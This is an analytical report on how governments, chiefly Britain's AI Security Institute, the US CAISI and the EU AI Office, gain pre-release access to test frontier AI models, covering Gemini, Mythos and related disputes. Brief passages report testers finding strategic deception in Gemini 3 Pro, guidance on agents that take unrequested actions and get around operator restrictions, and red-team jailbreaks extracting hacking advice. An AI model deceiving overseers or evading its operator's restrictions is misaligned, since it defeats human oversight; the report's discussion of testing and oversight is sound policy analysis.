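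Kevin Bankston of the Center for Democracy and Technology, an American think tank, called the report "meager". He thought the missing results suggested that Google had not finished its safety tests before the release, or even by the middle of April. He said it was also possible that Google had finished the tests but now withheld results until a model reached all its users. Google called any suggestion that it had gone back on its commitments "inaccurate" (Kahn and Nolan, 2025, *Google released safety risks report of Gemini 2.5 Pro*).

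On 28 April Google added results on weapons, hacking, AI research and deception. It mentioned "third-party external testers" but did not name them. By the end of June it had published longer technical reports, but PauseAI found that Google still did not name the testers in them or say whether any government had been involved.

Google did not answer the question about AISI until August, when TIME was preparing an article on a letter of complaint from British parliamentarians. The company said it had shared the model with AISI and with outside experts, including the firms Apollo Research, Dreadnode and Vaultis. But it had given AISI the model only after the release on 25 March. TIME did not report how long after the release AISI received the model, or when the three firms did.

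### Two readings of "deployed"

The Bletchley participants accepted that external evaluations should take place before and after frontier models "are deployed". If deployment begins when the public can use a model, outside testers needed to examine Gemini 2.5 Pro before 25 March. If it begins with general release, they had until at least 9 May, because the version of the model card Google published that day still described general availability as a future event. On the second reading, AISI may well have tested the model before deployment, even though millions of people were already using it.

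Doshi's explanation implies the second reading, at least for the purpose of publishing safety reports. Releasing a model in stages has some advantages. Users find faults that a company's own testers miss, and Google can change or withdraw a model that runs on its own computers. A company might also reasonably want to finish improving a model before writing a full report.

The critics' reading fits the purpose of the tests better, because a model can give the same help with a cyber attack whether Google labels it experimental or final. If Google later withdraws the model, people still have the answers it already gave them. Steven Croft, the Bishop of Oxford and a signatory of the letter, compared the release to a carmaker asking the public to report back when the brakes fail.

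The labels "experimental" and "preview" did not mark a real difference between models either. The scores in Google's April report on the "preview" came from the experimental model of 25 March. When Google released a newer version in May, the updated *Gemini 2.5 Pro Preview Model Card* renamed the earlier "preview" as "Gemini 2.5 Pro Experimental (03-25)".

The second reading would also let each company set its own deadline for government testing. A developer could offer a model to everyone, label it "experimental" for a year, and still describe a government test in the eleventh month as a test before deployment.

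Even on the critics' reading, Google did not break the Bletchley statement by withholding the model from AISI, because a private firm such as Apollo Research could have done the external evaluation instead. The April report mentions no outside testers, so it is doubtful, though not impossible, that any firm tested the model before 25 March.

Companies could use the word "frontier" as a similar loophole. In April 2025 OpenAI declined to publish a safety report for its new GPT-4.1, saying that other OpenAI models were stronger and that GPT-4.1 was "not a frontier model", Kahn and Nolan reported.

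### The parliamentarians' letter

PauseAI's British branch published the letter on 29 August 2025, after its volunteers had emailed MPs asking for their support. Sixty parliamentarians had signed, including the former defence secretary Des Browne. PauseAI UK's *Letter to Sir Demis Hassabis* (2025) now has 63 signatories, 14 of them MPs. Most of the others sit in the House of Lords or in the legislatures of Scotland, Wales and Northern Ireland.

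The signatories relied on the Frontier AI Safety Commitments, which Google had accepted at the Seoul summit in May 2024, and did not mention Bletchley Park. This was sensible because the companies themselves made the Seoul promises. The signatories cited three of them: to test models before deploying them, with input from independent evaluators as appropriate; to be open with the public about the tests; and to explain how, if at all, outsiders such as governments were involved. They accused Google of "a troubling breach of trust" and argued that a model anyone on the internet can use has been deployed "in every meaningful sense".

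They asked Google DeepMind to do three things:

- define deployment as the point when a model becomes publicly accessible
- publish a timetable for the safety reports on all its future models
- name the government agencies and other outside testers involved in each release, with the exact dates of their work

Google replied through the press that it was fulfilling its public commitments, including those from Seoul. *British lawmakers accuse Google DeepMind of ‘breach of trust’* (Nolan, 2025) quoted a spokesperson as saying that "rigorous safety checks", including by AISI, were part of the company's development process and that Gemini 2.5 was "no exception".

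The statement was true but misleading, because a reader would naturally assume that checks made during development come before the public gets the model. Fortune printed it without the date of AISI's access, which only TIME reported. In the replies that the two outlets published, Google did not accept the proposed definition or offer a timetable.

The signatories could have made similar complaints about other companies. By the end of August, xAI had published no safety report for Grok 4, released in July, and OpenAI had taken 22 days to publish one for its Deep Research tool, as long as Google took for its first report. Joseph Miller, director of PauseAI UK, told TIME that his group had focused on Google because DeepMind was nearby in London. He also said that voluntary commitments were "just not working" and called for regulation.

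### Late publication and late access

Critics complained that Google published its safety results late and that it gave AISI the model late. These are separate complaints, since a company could let AISI test a model for a month before launch and never tell anyone, or publish a long report on launch day that described only its own tests.

Google has a partial defence for the timing of its safety report. The companies at Seoul promised to report publicly on what their models could do but set no deadline, and a company that must publish on launch day may rush its tests. Still, most people would expect a safety report by the time they can use the product. Google's silence about AISI is harder to defend. It had promised to explain how governments were involved in its tests, but it took nearly five months to tell reporters who asked. Under the Seoul text, companies may hold back sensitive commercial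 information, but the fact that AISI had received a model already in public use hardly seems to qualify.

Late access matters more for the Bletchley agreement than the late report. Google could still publish a report in April on tests it had finished in March, but by then AISI had lost the chance to warn the company before the public got the model. The letter barely deals with late access, and none of its three requests is for Google to give AISI a model before release. The signatories probably didn't know that Google had failed to do so, since they complained that it would not say whether AISI had taken part at all.

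Google's own results suggest that AISI would have had reason to examine Gemini 2.5 Pro's ability to help with cyber attacks. The company sets "critical capability levels", at which a model could pose a significant risk of severe harm without further precautions, and an alert threshold well below each one. Gemini 2.5 Pro reached none of the critical levels but reached the alert threshold for cyber attacks. Google responded by planning more frequent tests and faster work on safeguards.

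Google did not date the tests, so it is unclear whether it knew this on 25 March. The company does not run every danger test before every release. It argues that its thresholds are low enough that if one model stays below them, any model it develops before the next round of tests should stay below the critical level. In the updated model card, Google wrote that its tests of Gemini 2.0 had made it confident that Gemini 2.5 was unlikely to reach the critical level. The prediction was right, but a government tester would want to check the new model itself, particularly because Google's confidence rested partly on its judgement of how quickly its models were improving.

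The case also weakens the idea that Google DeepMind cooperated in 2024 because its headquarters were in London. It was still based there in March 2025, and by then OpenAI and Anthropic had each let AISI test a model before release. A company's cooperation over one model was a poor guide to what it would do with the next. Google may have decided that AISI's testing only had to come before general release, or it may have been in a hurry, but it has given no reason for the change.

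### Gemini 3 and the agreement of December 2025

Google kept working with AISI after the dispute. In September, Hersey (2025) reported in *AI giants are shying from safety pledges and pushing voluntary model testing* that Google DeepMind, OpenAI and Anthropic were all still sharing models with the British and American testing bodies. But campaigners worried about what he called Google's "novel way to release new models".

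Google launched its next major model, Gemini 3, on 18 November (Hassabis, Kavukcuoglu and Pichai, 2025, *A new era of intelligence with Gemini 3*). In the *Gemini 3 Pro Frontier Safety Framework Report* (2025), published the same month, Google wrote that for the "first external deployment" of a new frontier model, it tests the model for severe dangers. This is closer to the definition the parliamentarians wanted, although Google did not say whether an experimental release would count.

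Outside testers had a larger part in assessing Gemini 3 Pro. Google used their findings in deciding whether the model had reached a critical level, so they must have had access to a version of it beforehand. They found that the model might save trained people time with chemical and biological work but gave little help to novices. They also found a "substantial propensity for strategic deception" in certain limited circumstances. Google's experts thought this was very unlikely to cause severe harm because the model was not good enough at acting unnoticed. In Google's own tests, Gemini 3 Pro solved 11 of the 12 hardest challenges in an established set of hacking tasks, compared with six for the Gemini 2.5 models, but none of the 13 harder challenges in a new set.

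The outside testers, whom Google did not name in the report, worked on an earlier version of the model that Google described as similar to the final one. AISI had been considering the same compromise in 2024.

AISI was probably one of them. A parliamentary question in January 2026 assumed that Google DeepMind had given AISI access to Gemini 3 before deployment, and asked whether four other developers had done the same with their latest models. Narayan replied that the government did not give "a running commentary" on models being tested, so he did not confirm the claim about Google either.

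The government and Google DeepMind formalised their relationship on 11 December 2025 in DSIT's *Memorandum of Understanding between the UK and Google DeepMind* (2025), signed by Hassabis and the technology secretary, Liz Kendall. The company agreed to give AISI "priority technical access to its frontier models" for safety and security research, and to exchange more technical information on what frontier models can do. The agreement lasts 36 months and is not legally binding.

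The memorandum's wording is weaker than one would expect after the argument over Gemini 2.5 Pro. Sunak had announced "early or priority access" in June 2023, but the memorandum keeps only "priority" and does not mention access before release. It also names the company as Google LLC, with an address in Mountain View, California. That doesn't settle where Google develops its models, but it gives little support to any British claim to be the home government.

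In *Deepening our partnership with the UK AI Security Institute* (2025), William Isaac and Owen Larter of Google DeepMind described plans to go beyond testing, with joint research on monitoring a model's reasoning and on AI's effects on people's wellbeing and the economy. They wrote that the company had worked with AISI since November 2023 "to test our most capable models", but did not mention that the public had access to one of those models before AISI did.

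### Gemini 4 Argon

Google was more cautious with Gemini 4 Argon, which it announced on 30 September 2026. It first offered the model only to vetted cybersecurity specialists and set no date for a public launch, according to BOL News' *Google restricts new Gemini AI model over misuse risks*. This release was actually limited, unlike the "experimental" one of 2025. Axadle's *Google Restricts Access to New AI Model Over Safety Concerns* reported that Google also gave the American government early access.

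On 12 October, according to The Indian Express, Narayan confirmed that AISI was evaluating Argon but did not say when it had received the model. This was a test before deployment under the definition in the parliamentarians' letter, because the public could not yet use Argon. If deployment instead begins with the first users outside the company, it is unclear whether AISI had the model before deployment, because the specialists had already had it for up to twelve days.

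Google now discloses much more in its published reports. The first model card for Gemini 2.5 Pro was about six pages long. In *Gemini 4 Argon*, the blogger thezvi reports that Google published a 14-page model card and a separate 217-page safety report for Argon, but still found that many of the results weren't explained well enough to interpret.

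## Government testing in the United States, the European Union and elsewhere

Google gave the American government early access to Gemini 4 Argon, roughly as the Bletchley participants had planned for a developer's home government. By then the United States had voluntary early-access agreements with five developers. The European Union had gone further in law. It can demand access to a model and fine a company that refuses, though probably only once the model is on the market. Most of the other participants have no publicly known access to unreleased models.

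### The American agreements

The US AI Safety Institute made its first agreements, with Anthropic and OpenAI, in August 2024. According to The Decoder's *US government now has pre-release access to AI models*, they covered joint safety assessments and research into reducing risks. The institute tested Claude 3.5 Sonnet and o1 within months.

The arrangement survived a change of president. When Howard Lutnick, Donald Trump's commerce secretary, renamed the institute CAISI in June 2025, he complained that national security had been used as a pretext for "censorship and regulations". But CAISI's new tasks included making voluntary agreements with developers and running unclassified evaluations of dangerous abilities, according to Investing News Network's *Trump Admin Strips "Safety" from AI Oversight Institute in Move to Rebrand*. CAISI would also look for hidden flaws in foreign systems.

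In May 2026 CAISI announced agreements with Google DeepMind, Microsoft and xAI. It had also renegotiated the two older ones to reflect the Trump administration's priorities, MeriTalk reported. The main published terms come from NIST's *CAISI Signs Agreements Regarding Frontier AI National Security Testing*:

- CAISI can evaluate models before the public gets them, and can assess them again afterwards.
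- Developers "frequently" supply versions with reduced or removed safeguards.
- The agreements support testing in classified environments.
- Evaluators from other parts of the government may take part. They give feedback through the TRAINS Taskforce, a group of national security experts from several agencies that CAISI convenes.

Classified testing could solve a problem AISI had in 2024, when its staff had to ask about harmless viruses because their questions passed through the companies' computers. If a model runs on a secure government system, testers can ask about actual weapons. NIST did not disclose how many tests had taken place this way or whether companies hand over model weights for them.

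By May 2026 CAISI had completed more than 40 evaluations, including some of unreleased advanced models. The total seems to include tests done after release, so it doesn't show how often the American government tested a model before its release. The British government's count of more than 30 models has the same flaw.

The announcement does not include the text of the agreements. It gives no minimum testing period, names none of the models and mentions only "voluntary product improvements" as a response to the findings. It does not explain what changed in the renegotiation, so outsiders cannot tell whether Anthropic and OpenAI have more or fewer obligations to the government than they did in 2024.

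Meta was not among the five companies taking part, although Tom's Hardware's *Google, Microsoft, and xAI agree to let US government test AI models* reported that every major American frontier developer now was. This is awkward for Meta because, when asked about British tests in 2024, Nick Clegg said the company's main relationship was with the American institute. Meta may have a less formal arrangement with CAISI, but neither side announced one that day.

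CAISI is fragile. It has no permanent basis in law, although some members of Congress have drafted bills to give it one. In April 2026 the administration pushed out its new director, Collin Burns, after four days in the job. He had worked at Anthropic, and The Washington Post reported that White House officials were worried about his ties to the company.

The Pentagon declared Anthropic a supply chain risk in March, after the company refused to loosen its models' restrictions on autonomous weapons. Anthropic sued, but it still renegotiated its testing agreement with CAISI. It may have valued the tests, or it may have wanted to avoid a second dispute with the same government. The government's ability to damage Anthropic's business in this way makes the agreement look less voluntary.

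### The executive order of June 2026

The White House's *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (2026), an executive order Trump issued on 2 June, set up a second route for testing. The order is mainly about hacking and followed Anthropic's announcement in April that its Claude Mythos model could find serious flaws in widely used software.

According to Tom's Hardware's *Trump signs AI executive order seeking 30-day government access to frontier models*, an early draft of the order would have made the review compulsory, and a later one, which Trump declined to sign in May, asked for access 90 days before release. Lennett (2026), in *Trump Signs Previously Shelved AI Executive Order*, called the May draft nearly identical to the final order, but the final order cut the access period from 90 days to 30, a large reduction for the testers.

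The order describes a process with four steps:

1. A developer asks the government whether a model it is working on counts as a "covered frontier model".
2. Officials measure the model's hacking ability with a classified benchmark. The director of the National Security Agency (NSA) decides, after consulting other agencies, whether the model is above the threshold.
3. If it is, the developer can give the government access for up to 30 days before releasing the model to "other trusted partners".
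4. The developer and the government choose those partners together. They would include operators of critical infrastructure, who could use the model to find and fix their own weaknesses.

The third step addresses the question raised by Google's "experimental" release of Gemini 2.5 Pro. The government gets access before the first release to outside partners, even if the public release comes much later. This deadline is earlier than the one the British parliamentarians wanted.

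The order does much less to guarantee the length of the test, because 30 days is a maximum. A company could give the NSA access for a single day and still comply. The order also gives nobody the power to delay a release, and Trump ruled out using this part of the order to make licensing or approval compulsory.

The first step allows contact with the government while a model is still in development, which is when some Bletchley participants had wanted testing to begin.

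### The unpublished framework

The agencies had 60 days to work out the details with developers and met the 1 August deadline. *US finalises voluntary tests for AI models' hacking powers* (Stanciuc, 2026) reports that the framework provides for cybersecurity assessments of frontier models before their wider release. CBS News reported in *Trump administration finalizes AI framework, official says* that the White House planned to discuss the framework with companies on 4 August.

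The White House did not publish its voluntary AI testing framework. *The White House says its AI framework is done* (Constantin, 2026) reported that the White House would not disclose who had seen it. *White House finalizes voluntary AI testing framework, keeps details under wraps* (Wang, 2026) found that the White House had also withheld the testing metrics and when companies would start using them.

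The framework was still secret on 10 September. Neither the government nor the companies have to publish a review's results or even disclose that it took place, according to CBS News' *White House framework for testing AI models remains hidden*. OpenAI chose to disclose its review, and Sam Altman said that the company had submitted its GPT-6 Astra model and that the process had been "productive".

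The two American routes compare as follows:

| Term | CAISI agreements | Framework under the June order |
|---|---|---|
| Who takes part | Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind, Microsoft and xAI | Any developer that volunteers |
| What the testers look for | Abilities and risks that matter for national security | Hacking ability |
| When they get the model | Before and after public release, for an unpublished period | Up to 30 days before release to trusted partners |
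| Safeguards | Often reduced or removed | Not published |
| Who decides what counts as dangerous | Not published | The director of the NSA decides which models are covered |
| Power to stop a release | None announced | None |

The government has good reason to keep the benchmark secret, because a developer that knew the threshold could aim just below it, and a hostile state could learn what the NSA considers dangerous. Neither risk explains why the government also withholds the start date and the number of models it has reviewed.

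*Towards Evidence-Based Frontier AI Safety* (2026), from the Federation of American Scientists, a research organisation, makes the more specific criticism that the director of the NSA both sets the standard and judges models against it, so no outside expert can catch a mistake. The Federation suggested bringing in federally funded research centres such as MIT Lincoln Laboratory, which already do secret work and don't depend on AI companies for money. This seems a sensible answer to the secrecy problem, but it would take time, and the government may have a model for only a few weeks.

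The Federation also wanted the government to publish criteria for choosing trusted partners. Juan Londoño of the Cato Institute, a libertarian think tank, told The Register that officials could use such powers against companies in conflict with the administration, according to Tom's Hardware. This was a reasonable concern, given how the Pentagon had treated Anthropic.

### CAISI and the White House

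In late September 2026 Trump ordered federal agencies to write "super intelligence" instead of "artificial intelligence" in most official documents, according to TechRadar's *Elon Musk is renaming SpaceXAI to match Trump's new ‘Super Intelligence Force’*. CAISI therefore became CAISSI, the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence.

On 12 October, CNA's *US AI testing agency officials to move to White House* repeated a report by The Information that the administration planned to move three senior CAISSI officials to the White House. They would report to Michael Kratsios, Trump's science adviser, and Sean Cairncross, the national cyber director. A White House official gave poor coordination with the Commerce Department, CAISSI's parent department, as the reason.

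Four weeks later, two former officials gave a similar account in the Associated Press's *Staff at U.S. Center for AI Safety* (2026) and said that the White House arrangement was informal. Critics feared that officials might alter or mute CAISI's findings to suit the industry, while others thought that being closer to the president could bring it more influence and money. CAISI's annual budget is about an eighth of AISI's. Chris Fall, who replaced Burns as its head, resigned after a few months, and the head of NIST has been filling in.

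Outsiders cannot easily check whether the critics are right, because CAISI has stopped publishing its research. In August members of Congress began asking why it no longer released reports on how safely certain AI systems performed. When a testing body publishes its results, the public has some chance of noticing political interference.

CAISI still publishes guidance. *Key Practices for Incident Readiness and Response* (NIST, NSA and CISA, October 2026) contains ten voluntary practices for companies that train or test AI agents. They concern incidents in which an agent takes significant actions that nobody told it to take and gets around its operator's restrictions. One practice is to notify the government. Since such incidents can happen during training, this could give officials an earlier warning than a test just before launch, but companies decide whether to report.

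The administration has also encouraged developers to arrange their own checks. In September several large companies signed voluntary commitments at the White House on internal evaluations and external audits. Logan Koepke of Upturn, a non-profit organisation, asked the Associated Press what role was left for government testing if companies hire their own evaluators. The best answer is probably classified testing, which a private auditor would struggle to do, although the public learns almost nothing about those tests.

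These arrangements may not last. Trump has created a Super Intelligence Force under Jay Clayton, the director of national intelligence, and given it 120 days to recommend what the federal government should do about AI, so its report should arrive in early 2027.

### The European Commission's legal power

Since 2 August 2026, European Union law has allowed the European Commission's AI Office to demand technical documents from developers of general-purpose models, evaluate the models itself, order corrections and impose fines, according to Help Net Security's *EU begins enforcing AI Act, putting AI models under the microscope* (2026).

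The fines can reach €15 million or 3% of a company's worldwide annual turnover. According to Mondaq's *The European Commission’s First Use Of EU AI Act Investigatory Powers*, obstructing an evaluation is one of the offences, and the Commission can restrict a model's availability in Europe in serious cases. AISI and CAISI have no comparable powers.

An evaluation normally starts with a request for information. If the answers don't show whether the developer is complying with the AI Act, the AI Office can evaluate the model under Article 92. A warning about a dangerous model may also lead to an evaluation. *EU's landmark AI Act imposes sweeping controls on tech giants*, in The Brussels Times, reported that the AI Office has a Scientific Panel of 60 independent experts, which had already met by the end of July. Under European Commission rules, the panel can send the AI Office a formal alert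 if a simple majority of its members agree.

When the AI Office asks for access to a model, the European Commission's *Article 92* requires it to give the legal basis, purpose and reasons for the request, set a deadline, and warn of the fines for refusing. The Commission can appoint independent experts to do the testing. It can ask for access through an interface or other technical means, including source code, and must specify which components it wants and on what conditions.

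A draft of the detailed rules also mentioned model weights and the computers that host the model, according to the law firm CMS. The companies refused to give British officials their weights in 2023. The final rules came into force on 10 August, eight days after the enforcement powers did, according to Future of Life Institute's *Evaluations and Proceedings Implementing Act*.

The Commission probably cannot use this power before a release. Stan (2026) reported in *The EU can now inspect AI models, block market access* that it can. But the Act's definition of a general-purpose model, which the Future of Life Institute reproduces beside Article 92, excludes models used for "research, development or prototyping activities before they are placed on the market". A model that a developer is still testing internally seems to fall under this exception.

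The Commission could have a good claim to evaluate some models before their general release. A developer might be using a finished model for ordinary work inside the company, which is hardly prototyping. Or it might have sold early access to a few European banks, in which case the model is probably on the market even though the public cannot use it.

Even so, the procedure would be slow. The AI Office has to send questions, wait for the answers, find them inadequate and then request access, and a company could easily launch its model in the meantime. The Commission's power is therefore better suited to investigating a model already in use. Britain and the United States, by contrast, can test models before release, but only if the developer agrees.

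The Commission sent its first requests for information in late August. Mondaq dates them to the 29th, while Mätzler's *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information* dates them to the 24th. One set concerned safety, security and independent outside evaluations. The Commission did not name the recipients, but Henna Virkkunen, the commissioner responsible, reportedly confirmed that they included developers of some of the most advanced models. Another set went to more than 30 companies that had not published summaries of their training data.

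No evaluation under Article 92 has become public. The AI Office still seems to be working out how to run some of them. In the European Commission's *Call for participants*, it asked experts for advice on "embedded" evaluations of the riskiest models, which presumably means placing evaluators inside a company. It held an earlier workshop on how qualified and independent outside evaluators need to be, the subject of the Commission's *Requirements for qualified independent external evaluators of General-Purpose AI models*.

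Campaigners wanted the Commission to move faster. *Brussels Gains New AI Act Enforcement Powers as Autonomous AI Tests Regulators* (Soares, 2026) reports that Chloé Touzet of SaferAI, one of the groups behind an open letter on the subject, said the first three to six months would probably set the tone for years. It also reports that Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Microsoft, Mistral and OpenAI had signed a voluntary code showing how they would comply with the Act, but Meta had not. Meta still has to obey the Act, so the law covers a company that a voluntary agreement alone would not.

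In May 2026, before the powers took effect, the Commission depended on the companies' goodwill. OpenAI offered it access to a new cybersecurity model, GPT-5.5 Cyber. The Decoder's *The EU wants to regulate AI but needs OpenAI and Anthropic* reported that Anthropic had held four or five meetings with the Commission about Mythos without agreeing to provide access. A Commission spokesperson would not confirm whether the Commission had asked for the model. The Commission had not yet decided which of its departments would use OpenAI's model, which suggests that it was not very well prepared to test either one.

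### Sharing results and methods

The Bletchley governments planned to share both the outcomes of their tests and their methods, and they have done more about the methods.

In *The UK's Contribution to Developing the International Governance of AI Safety*, Rachovitsa counts seven governments that followed Britain in setting up national institutes within about two years: the United States, Japan, Singapore, South Korea, Canada, France and India. All but India had taken part in the Bletchley session on testing. In 2024 they formed the International Network of AI Safety Institutes to share resources and run joint evaluations.

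The network has held at least three joint testing exercises. Britain helped to lead the second and third, but the United States took part in neither. The other members could still compare methods, but the American absence was a serious loss because nearly every important model was developed in the United States.

The members also disagreed about what to test for. Rachovitsa reported that Britain and the United States had narrowed their own institutes' work to security and proposed a new name for the network, which the other members rejected. The director of South Korea's institute said in response to the new British and American policies that "safety risks don't suddenly disappear". A government worried about biased or manipulative chatbots may get little help from a partner that now tests mainly for hacking and weapons.

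Britain and the United States have continued to cooperate. They shared methods and results when they jointly tested Claude 3.5 Sonnet and o1 in 2024. *Towards technical best practice for frontier AI development*, which Britain's AI Security Institute published in October 2026, still named CAISSI as one of the institute's partners.

Other countries have less reason to expect American results. Suppose the NSA finds that a new model is exceptionally good at breaking into power companies' computers, and the developer plans to sell it in Germany. Under the Bletchley statement, the United States would plan to tell Germany if it could do so safely, securely and appropriately. In the June order, Trump told agencies to share their assessments with developers and researchers "as appropriate" but didn't mention other governments. The NSA might still warn Germany through intelligence channels. But because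 the benchmark is classified, American officials could easily decide that sharing the result was unsafe, and the statement would allow them to withhold it.

### Governments without known access

Of the eleven governments at the Bletchley session, only the United States and Britain are publicly known to have tested unreleased frontier models. Singapore may have come close. Rachovitsa says its institute, like the American and British ones, has partnerships that give it access to leading developers' models, but does not specify whether this includes models before release. OpenAI offered the European Union GPT-5.5 Cyber, but the EU's legal power probably starts too late to guarantee early access to any other model.

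Australia, Canada, France, Germany, Italy, Japan and South Korea have no publicly known pre-release access to models. Some of them may have private arrangements, since even Britain will not name the companies that supply it with models. Altman also spoke in September of working closely with safety institutes "in the U.S., the U.K. and elsewhere in the world", but did not identify the others.

France is the most surprising country on the list because it has a national institute and, under the statement, was the home government for Mistral's frontier models.

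## British access to Claude Mythos and the American request to withhold models in 2026

In April 2026 Anthropic announced Claude Mythos Preview, a model it kept from the public because it feared the model could find and exploit security flaws in networks around the world. The Indian Express reported that AISI was the only government organisation outside the United States to receive it for safety testing. Five months later Anthropic launched a newer version, Mythos 5.1, for American organisations only, so AISI did not get it. By the end of September the White House had reportedly asked both Anthropic and OpenAI to withhold new models from AISI until American agencies had reviewed them.

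### Claude Mythos Preview and GPT-6 Astra

AISI's access to Anthropic's models had become much deeper since the first test of Claude 3.5 Sonnet in 2024, which some outsiders suspected was shallow. According to eWeek's *Anthropic Keeps Latest Claude Model From UK Pre-Release Testing*, Anthropic said in September 2025 that it had given government researchers its systems at several stages of development, in configurations the public never saw, along with internal security information. They also worked with early safeguards and with data from its classifiers, the programs that screen requests and answers for dangerous material. Anthropic changed its defences in response to their findings. This access is close to what AISI had asked of developers in October 2024, although the account is the company's own.

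AISI released its findings on Mythos Preview six days after the announcement. In an open letter to business leaders on 15 April, the UK government said AISI had found the model "substantially more capable at cyber offence" than any it had assessed before. AISI also estimated that frontier models' abilities in this area were doubling every four months, rather than every eight as before, which raises annual growth from nearly threefold to eightfold.

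One of AISI's tests in April and May was a simulated 32-step attack on a network. Testers run these simulations on a "cyber range", a set of isolated computers arranged like an organisation's real network. The hacking challenges that AISI gave Claude 3.5 Sonnet and o1 in 2024 were mostly separate puzzles, whereas in a long simulation the model has to use what it gained at one step to reach the next, so it needs to be reliable as well as skilled.

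A model with a 90% chance of completing each step, and no second attempts, would complete all 32 steps about 3% of the time. With a 98% chance at each step, it would do so about 52% of the time. Real models can retry a failed step, and some steps are harder than others, but a fairly modest improvement in reliability can still turn a model that almost never finishes an attack into one that often does. A simulation without security staff watching for intruders can overstate a model's ability.

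AISI's test of Mythos Preview was useful whether or not Anthropic changed anything, because it let the government warn British companies about the model within days and cite its own evidence. AISI can't take credit for keeping the model from the public, since Anthropic had already decided to do that.

There is also better evidence than in 2024 that developers act on AISI's findings. Xander Davies, who leads the institute's red team, told The New York Times (in an article republished by The Indian Express) that companies try to fix the problems his team finds and then report back. His team had recently needed about six hours to get hacking advice out of OpenAI's newest chatbot. *Britain's AI Assurance Approach Needs a Second Act* (Cavanaugh and Camilleri, 2026) cites the annual report of AISI's parent department in crediting the institute's pre-deployment tests with identifying dozens of vulnerabilities.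 Davies and the department both have an interest in saying that the tests work, but neither of the joint reports published in 2024 had claimed any fixes.

Other governments noticed the Mythos test. Liz Kendall, then technology secretary, said in late April that many countries wanted to learn from AISI, and that Britain would work on AI security with other "middle powers" such as France, Germany and Canada. According to Reuters' *UK to work with other 'middle powers' on AI security, minister says* (2026), she added that this should not be seen as weakening Britain's "deep, close and enduring relationship" with the United States. She had good reason to be careful, because AISI's standing with those countries rested largely on its access to American models.

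AISI still had access to OpenAI's models at the start of September. A Cabinet Office spokesperson said AISI had tested GPT-6 Astra, OpenAI's most powerful model, before its public release, according to ITPro's *Anthropic reportedly withholds access to Mythos 5.1 from UK safety testing body*. The spokesperson did not say how long AISI had the model or which safeguards were on.

### The export restrictions of June

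The United States had already shown that it could cut off foreign access to a model by law. On 12 June Howard Lutnick, the commerce secretary, sent Anthropic an export control directive to suspend all foreign nationals' access to two new models, Fable 5 and Mythos 5, according to *Gatekeeping the Frontier* by RUSI, a defence and security research institute in London. Fable 5 was the first Mythos-class model that Anthropic had released to the public.

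American officials were worried about a jailbreak. Anthropic suspended both models for all users, although it suggested the problem was only a "potential narrow, non-universal jailbreak", ITPro reported. The government lifted the restrictions after Anthropic tightened its safeguards and offered American officials expanded early access.

Four days after the directive, a minister told the House of Lords that AISI had been one of a handful of organisations with access to "both Mythos and Fable" before their release, so it had done its early tests by the time Lutnick acted. The minister also pointed to £1.6 billion of planned investment in Britain's own AI capabilities, including £1.1 billion for hardware. This investment might eventually reduce the country's dependence on American companies, but it would not help AISI test the next Claude model.

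The directive applied to models already in use and was not aimed at AISI, but it changed everyone's bargaining position. Anthropic now knew that the US government could cut off foreign customers from its models at very short notice (one peer told the Lords that Trump had given the company less than 90 minutes), and it had ended the dispute by giving American officials more access. A company in that position would think hard before ignoring even a voluntary request from the same government. RUSI suggested at the time that the directive could begin a wider shift towards treating AI development as a security matter.

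### Claude Mythos 5.1

Anthropic launched Mythos 5.1, which had relaxed safeguards, on 1 September for approved partners in Project Glasswing, a programme it had formed after launching the original Mythos. In its announcement, Anthropic wrote that Mythos 5.1 was "only available to a set of U.S. organizations" and that the company was working with the American government to add domestic and international partners as quickly as possible.

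The Financial Times then reported that Anthropic had declined to submit the model to AISI, although it had given similar American organisations access. According to ITPro, British officials whom the newspaper did not name were concerned about a "wider protectionist shift" among American technology companies.

On 9 September Ed Davey, the Liberal Democrat leader, asked the new prime minister, Andy Burnham, about the report in the House of Commons. Burnham agreed that AI posed risks to national security and said it could also provide solutions, according to LBC's *PM acknowledges AI ‘risks’*. The Cabinet Office said that AISI was still working closely with Anthropic, and cited the test of GPT-6 Astra the week before. But Astra is an OpenAI model, so the test did not show whether AISI had seen Mythos 5.1.

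In a letter to Liam Byrne MP published in September, AISI's director, Henry de Zoete, acknowledged that the institute did not have the model. The Indian Express reported that de Zoete wrote that Anthropic had made clear no organisation outside the United States had access to it. The Business and Trade Committee (2026), a group of MPs chaired by Byrne, had asked in July to meet AISI, and Byrne had written to de Zoete on 7 September to press for a date.

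This was an unusual admission, because ministers had refused since 2024 to say which companies were withholding models. It also presented Anthropic's refusal as favourably as possible, since it meant that Britain had been treated no worse than any other foreign country. But Anthropic had strongly favoured Britain over other foreign countries in April, and AISI had now lost that special position for at least one model.

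It is unclear who made the decision. The Financial Times attributed it to Anthropic, which did not explain itself when ITPro asked. Anthropic's announcement suggests that the company needed to consult the American government before giving the model to anyone abroad, and an American official later described a general policy of reviewing new models first. Anthropic was most likely doing what the American government wanted, though no published document establishes this. If so, the British officials who accused the companies of protectionism were blaming the wrong party.

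The case also shows a weakness in the parliamentarians' 2025 proposal to define deployment as starting when the public can use a model. Under that definition, AISI could still test Mythos 5.1 "before deployment" months later, even though private organisations were already using it. A definition based on first use outside the company would work better for models that may never be released to the public.

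### The White House request and its reported withdrawal

On 24 September, two days after Burnham and Trump met at the United Nations in New York, Politico reported that the White House had asked OpenAI and Anthropic not to share new models with AISI until the American government had tested them. The request came from the White House's Office of the National Cyber Director, according to *White House wants US review before UK AI Security Institute tests* (Stan, 2026).

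Neither government had published the request, so the evidence for it came from unnamed people. A senior official in the Trump administration defended the policy to Politico, and a British official confirmed Politico's report to Bloomberg the next day. Anthropic and OpenAI declined to comment, and the White House did not reply to either outlet.

This is stronger than most anonymous evidence because the two officials worked for governments with opposing interests, and the American official explained the request instead of denying it. It is reasonable to believe that the White House made the request. The reports are less clear about when it did so, which models it meant and how long the American review would take.

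Politico wrote that Anthropic appeared to have complied so far, citing Mythos 5.1. Kelly (2026), in *OpenAI and Anthropic could withhold new AI models*, went further and linked the request to Anthropic's Claude Opus 5.5 and OpenAI's GPT-6 Sol and GPT-6 Luna, all launched on 22 September. He described Opus 5.5 as the second model in a month that Anthropic had declined to submit. AISI may well have had no access to these models before their launch, but no official had said so. The Indian Express noted in October that ministers had never confirmed any loss of access beyond Mythos 5.1.

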